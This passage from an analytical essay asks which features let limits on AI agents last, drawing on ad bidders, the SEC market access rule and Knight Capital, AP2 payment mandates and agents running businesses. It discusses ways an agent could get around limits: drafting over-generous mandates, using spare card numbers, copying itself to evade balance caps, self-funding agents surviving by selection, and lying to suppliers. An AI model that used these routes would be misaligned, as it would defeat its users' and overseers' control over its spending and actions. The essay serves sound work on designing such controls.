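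It can also be unclear whether an agent controls its money. Yu and colleagues looked closely at ten AI investment projects and found that only three actively traded pooled funds. Four of the ten had public blockchain addresses, but the records could not show whether software or a person had started each transaction.

Andon Labs, which runs the vending tests, has also put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as in effect the chief executive, choosing the stock and the prices. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days after the shop opened, it lists a bank account among the things it controls. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Luna started with $100,000, had lost around $13,000, and estimated that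 the shop needed about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

Some agents have brought in small amounts of money. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes four agents that raised $2,000 in 30 days in 2025, but the money went to charity. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post.

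### Paying its own way

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers what it costs to run:

> expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

They do not say what the blogging agent cost, but they mention one recent model that can run for about a dollar an hour. At that price, running nonstop for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200 before any other expenses.

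Running costs change the example of the two agents. Suppose an agent earns 10% a period but pays $12 a period for computing. If it starts with $100, it earns less than it spends and runs out of money in the nineteenth period. If it starts with $150, it has about $415 after 24 periods. Retained earnings therefore help only an agent that is already large enough or profitable enough to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues found little evidence in April 2026 that any agent could support itself for long.

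Some developers are building agents that depend on their earnings. A developer known as Sigil describes an agent with no human operator that must pay for the computer it runs on and "stops existing" if it can't. If such agents became profitable, they would face a kind of selection that autobidders have not faced. Those that earned more than they spent would keep running, whether or not anyone approved of their methods.

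An owner could still take the agent's earnings, as in advertising. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the agent pays part of its surplus to its developer whenever its balance passes a threshold. If the threshold were $100 and the agent paid its whole surplus, the reinvesting agent in the earlier example would become the capped one. Because developers profit from such arrangements, Qu and colleagues expect them to appear before fully independent agents do.

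But a cap on each agent's balance does not limit how many agents there are. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent able to rent servers could also start copies of itself, and that the group would survive if new copies appeared faster than anyone could shut them down. Ten copies with $98.50 each would all be under a $100 cap but would together control $985.

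## Which features would have to carry over to general AI agents

An autobidder can't get around a cap by starting copies of itself. The ad market has other features that help limits last, and general AI agents may lack some or all of them. Six look important:

1. *Outside enforcement.* Something other than the agent blocks any action that would break the limit.
2. *No way to change the limit.* Nothing the agent can do will loosen the limit or get around it.
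3. *Low cost.* Keeping the limit puts the agent and its user at little disadvantage to rivals.
4. *Frequent feedback and recoverable losses.* Results arrive often, and no single mistake is ruinous.
5. *No retained earnings.* The agent can't use its gains to act on a larger scale.
6. *A controller who gains.* Whoever could loosen the limit is better off keeping it.

An ad bidder with a budget has nearly all of these features, so the ad market alone can't show which ones matter. Automated trading and AI shopping each lack some of them.

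### Trading programs and the market access rule

A trading program can take almost as few actions as an autobidder, since it can only place and cancel orders. But it can commit huge sums in seconds, and the firm that runs it can reinvest the profits in trading.

Investors normally reach a stock exchange through a broker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, described "naked" access in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Some brokers let customers' programs send orders straight to an exchange without checking them first, and some simply relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

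Naked access fits the sceptic's prediction better than anything in the ad market does. Checks take time, and in securities trading speed earns money. The SEC noted that direct access could make customers' trading faster and cheaper and help brokers compete for business. A natural reading is that competition caused brokers to drop their checks, though the SEC did not say so.

The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. A broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like an error. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over these checks, so a customer can't switch them off to gain speed. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule covers every US stock exchange,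 which makes it harder for firms to move their trading to wherever the checks are weakest.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012, a year after brokers first had to comply. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old part of the software, Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested Power Peg afterward.

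In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code that reused the switch for an old program, Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On August 1, orders that reached that server activated Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer counted the shares already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

The missing counter would have limited the result the program sought, and few autobidders have such a limit. A program filling an order for 1,000 shares gains nothing by trading one more. Knight's order software handled at least about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a program that stops at a set amount can do well in a very competitive market. It stops there because the customer has set the amount, and the customer may still want unlimited profit.

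Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but no automatic control connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of positions. If these grew at a steady pace, they passed the limit within the first second.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. An internal system sent them 97 emails about it before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Managers could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code started trading from those as well.

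### How a spending mandate works

A shopping agent can do much more than a trading program. It reads websites, compares products and may negotiate with sellers, but the payment system can still cap what it spends. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Mastercard has introduced a virtual card for AI agents. The cardholder can limit how much the agent spends, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout.

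The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a public design for such limits. The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, now hosts work on it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available and to spend no more than $1,000.

The agent first drafts two *mandates*, or digital permissions. One covers what it may buy and from whom, and the other covers the payment. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the payment mandate can set a maximum price, a list of permitted sellers, a range of dates and a total budget for repeated purchases. The user sees both mandates on a screen that must run on fixed code, without a language model, and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The screen then adds a cryptographic signature. If the agent later changed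 $1,000 to $2,000, the signature would no longer match.

The user can now leave. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a cart, the seller signs it, and the agent sends the details along with the user's mandates. The company that holds the user's card details checks the price and the seller before it releases the payment, and the seller checks the items. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires fixed code for these checks too. If the tickets cost $1,040, the payment fails even if the agent has good reasons to buy them.

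AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that the protocol can't prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and aims to limit the damage that any agent can do.

### What a mandate leaves out

The cap limits the loss but doesn't ensure a good purchase. An agent that pays $990 for tickets worth $400 has stayed within its mandate. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) makes a similar point about a $3,000 holiday, for which the customer has approved a budget but not every choice within it. The Legal Context Protocol, a separate standard, records the terms an agent accepts and halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

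A mandate can also be wrong from the start, because the agent drafts it. If the agent sets a spending limit of $10,000 instead of $1,000 and the user approves the mandate without reading it, every later check will enforce the wrong limit. AP2 does not specify how the agent should work out what the user wants.

A compromised agent could also try to use one mandate twice, for example by approving two $900 carts at once under a $1,000 mandate meant for a single purchase. Each cart would be within the limit. AP2 forbids this, but the main safeguard is on the agent's side, preferably in fixed code around the language model. Payment companies may reject overlapping requests but don't have to. Similarly, a total budget works only if somebody keeps a running record of what the agent has spent.

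AP2 does not yet cover one agent handing a mandate to another, and it leaves the details of resolving disputes to others. Mastercard keeps a record of what the cardholder authorised, but Sataua reports that when Fortune asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside those instructions, the company didn't specify. A payment mandate also doesn't restrict what the agent tells a seller.

These systems are also new. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and card networks do not yet routinely share what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still needs to set common standards for doing so.

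### The four cases compared

The table applies the six conditions to these cases and to an agent that runs a whole business, as in Andon Labs' tests. The entries are judgements, and some depend on which limit is being considered.

| Condition | Ad bidder | Trading program under the US rule | Shopping agent with a payment cap | Agent running a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside enforcement | Yes, for budgets | Yes, if the broker complies | Yes, for payments | Only for money |
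| No way to change the limit | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Low cost | Usually | Yes, because rivals share it | Yes | Unknown |
| Frequent feedback and recoverable losses | Yes | Feedback only | Partly | Rarely |
| No retained earnings | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A controller who gains | Mostly | Partly | Yes | For some limits |

*Outside enforcement* covers some of an agent's limits but not others. Google's billing system caps an advertiser's bill, but the bidder has to keep to the cost target. A broker's controls can also block an order, though Knight Capital's case shows that a legal duty to have controls doesn't guarantee that they exist. A shopping agent's payment cap limits only its payments. A bank can cap a business agent's spending but can't control the emails it sends.

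*The agent can't change its own limit.* A bid can't alter a budget, and an order can't alter a broker's capital limit. A shopping agent can't alter a signed mandate, but it can draft a generous one for the user to approve. It could also avoid the mandate by using an ordinary card number, if the user has left one where the agent can find it. A business agent can raise its own spending limit by earning more, and the agents in Andon Labs' fifteen real businesses could also create more agents.

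Limits on a general agent would have to handicap it only slightly. A loose cost target barely handicaps a bidder, though a strict one can make it lose auctions. A check that slows a trading firm puts it behind its rivals if it alone uses the check, but not if the law requires every firm to use it. A shopper loses little by ruling out purchases they didn't want anyway. Nobody has measured how much such limits would handicap a business agent.

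Autobidders get frequent feedback and can recover from their losses, because they make many small purchases and can correct a mistake in the next auction. Knight's software also got results almost instantly, but its mistakes built up just as fast. A shopper can often return shoes but not a concert ticket after the concert, and may buy too rarely to notice a pattern. Andon Labs' real businesses made too few sales to learn much from, and a supplier might not discover a lie for months, if ever.

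Autobidders retain no earnings because the advertiser keeps the gains. Shopping agents also retain none because they have no gains to keep, but trading firms and business agents can reinvest their profits.

*A controller who gains from the limit.* An advertiser benefits from its own budget, and Google benefits from selling limits that customers trust, but the August 2026 change showed that Google had no such interest in keeping costs below the target. A broker wants to avoid ruin, but it doesn't bear all the harm from a faulty program. In 75 stocks, Knight's accidental trades made up over 20% of trading and helped move the price by more than 5%, so some other investors got worse prices. Shoppers pay for their agents' mistakes and seem to want control. Sataua cites a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide in which only 7% of US and British fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant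 buy without their approval, even under predefined conditions. The user of a business agent has the same reason to keep a spending limit, but may gain if the agent breaks a rule against lying to suppliers.

### Which conditions are necessary

A limit on a general AI agent seems to hold only if whoever controls the limit has a reason to keep it. Outside enforcement can't replace that reason, because whoever controls the enforcement needs one too. Before 2011, for example, brokers were free to check every order in advance, and some chose not to.

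The more an owner loses by keeping a limit, the stronger the reason for it has to be. A shopper will keep a cap that has no downside, even if its benefit is small. A limit that loses business to rivals will last only if the owner has a strong interest in keeping it or a law requires it.

Some limits probably don't need outside enforcement. Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices in Andon Labs' tests, although nothing prevented it from doing so. Developers may have to rely on training for limits that code can't check, such as honesty. But the developer then becomes the controller and needs a reason to keep training agents that way, even if customers prefer less scrupulous ones. Four Arena games are also a short test of whether trained restraint lasts.

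If a limit depends on outside enforcement, the agent must have no way to change it. A $1,000 mandate doesn't cap spending at $1,000 if the agent can approve another one on the user's behalf. A bidder meets this condition automatically because it can do so little. For a general agent, someone has to block each way around the limit separately, including spare card numbers, new accounts and copies of the agent. I think this is the hardest condition to carry over, because the abilities that make a general agent useful also give it more ways around the limit.

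Frequent feedback and recoverable losses help but don't seem necessary, because a check before each action can replace them. Knight had plenty of feedback but no effective check. A check that blocked trades once the account reached $2 million would have worked even if nobody read the emails. Such checks matter more for a business agent, which gets less feedback than a bidder.

Whether retained earnings matter depends on the kind of limit. Trading firms can keep their profits and still check each order, so limits on individual orders don't require a ban on retained earnings. But the SEC's rule restrains reckless orders without keeping firms small, because it requires only "appropriate" capital thresholds, and a firm that doubles its capital can presumably justify higher ones. A cap on an agent's total size is harder to maintain if the agent retains its earnings and can copy itself.

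### Law in place of a platform owner

Stock trading suggests that law can do much of what a platform owner does. Google can impose a billing cap on every advertiser because all their bids pass through its system. No single company handles every order across the US stock exchanges, so the SEC imposed one rule on every broker with access to them. If all agents that run businesses had to reach banks or marketplaces through licensed firms, a regulator could impose similar duties on those firms.

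Law is slower and less reliable than code, however. Google's cap works automatically, while the SEC had to rely on each broker to build its own controls. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied with the rule. The SEC found that the controls had fallen short since the rule first applied, but it brought its case only after the disaster. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The loss was about 38 times as large, and probably a far stronger warning to other brokers.

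A third possibility is a shared standard such as AP2, which doesn't need a dominant owner or a new law but binds only the companies that adopt it. Voluntary adoption may be enough for spending caps, because shoppers and card companies both want them. A standard that banned agents from lying to suppliers would work less well, because a business that gained from lying could choose a payment company or marketplace that hadn't adopted it.

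Laws may also be hard to enforce against agents that can move between countries. A broker has to connect to a US exchange to trade there, so the SEC can enforce its rule at that point. An agent that sells software online could rent servers in one country and take payments in another, so one country's rule might only push it elsewhere.

### What so few cases can show

A critic could fairly object that four cases can't isolate the causes. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the table contains four. The ad bidder meets nearly every condition and the business agent meets few, so comparing them can't show which differences matter. A seventh condition, such as the industry's age, might fit just as well.

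The cases also cover different lengths of time. Target CPA is nineteen years old and US brokers have had to check orders for about fifteen years, but AP2 is only at version 0.2 and Andon Labs' real businesses ran for 77 hours. The SEC's two documents also don't show how well brokers other than Knight have complied.

This objection rules out a precise ranking of the conditions and means the list may be incomplete. It is weaker against the claim that a condition is not strictly necessary, because one good counterexample is enough to show that. If most brokers do check their orders in advance, trading shows that such a limit can last among firms that retain their earnings.

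The SEC traced Knight's failure from the missed server to the account limit that no automatic control enforced, so the lesson from Knight also doesn't depend on comparing it with other cases. A working control on that limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. But Knight's program was only repeating an error, whereas a capable general agent might look for another way to trade if a control blocked its first attempt.
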